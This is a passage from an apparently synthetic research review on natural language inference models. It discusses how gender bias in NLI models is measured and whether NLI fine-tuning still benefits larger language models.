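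A rival explanation is that the models answer "neutral" more often. If a model gives "The nurse is a woman" an entailment probability of 0.10 and "The nurse is a man" 0.04, its exact scores favour the stereotype, but it labels both sentences neutral, so the preference disappears. Across three models and four tests, the exact scores after MultiNLI training were fairer than the pretrained model's in only five of 12 comparisons, although some pretrained models looked fair because they were close to guessing. Labels were fairer than exact scores in 11 of 12. MultiNLI training seems to have left many of the associations in place and added a threshold that hides them.

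BERT's results partly reflect overuse of one label, since it often failed to choose a gender even when the word "aunt" made it clear. DeBERTa recognised gender 97.5% of the time and still showed little gender preference for professions. A model with a sound standard of evidence would behave this way, though linking "aunt" with "feminine" requires only knowing what the word means.

In other tests, NLI models used the neutral label too little. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports that models with almost 90% accuracy on ordinary test pairs gave the correct neutral answer at most about half the time on pairs about gender. A typical pair has the premise "The doctor bought a bagel" and the hypothesis "The man bought a bagel". The sentences differ by one word, so a model that relies on word overlap could make many of these errors without any stereotype.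 *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference* (2023) argues that counting neutral answers can't distinguish bias from error. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) found that small changes of wording, such as adding a negation, could change the measured bias by 28 points and reverse the ranking of two models.

### NLI data and larger models

The benefit of NLI data doesn't simply shrink as pretrained models improve. In Phang and colleagues' test results, the gain from fine-tuning first on the best of their extra tasks fell from 3.7 points for ELMo to 2.8 for GPT and 1.4 for BERT. But XLNet, a stronger model than BERT, still gained about five points from 8,500 pairs. Results for newer models are mixed. Training on MultiNLI slightly lowered LLaMA-3-8B's scores on Levy/Holt, while MiniCheck's successful training included ANLI pairs, though adding more of them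 didn't help.

*Beyond the Next Token* (2025) lists NLI among the earlier approaches to classifying texts without examples, and describes newer methods that take the category directly from a language model's output. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) uses NLI models to check other language models' written reasoning for bias, with the reasoning as the premise. These uses show that NLI is still a convenient format, but they don't test whether its labels teach a large model anything.

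A direct test would be to fine-tune separate copies of a current model on MultiNLI, on the same pairs with shuffled labels, and on an equal number of questions about passages. The copy trained on shuffled labels would show what the sentences and format contribute, and the copy trained on questions would show whether inference labels add anything beyond other labelled practice. All the copies would need testing on tasks that require facts and, separately, on tasks that require noticing when the evidence is insufficient.
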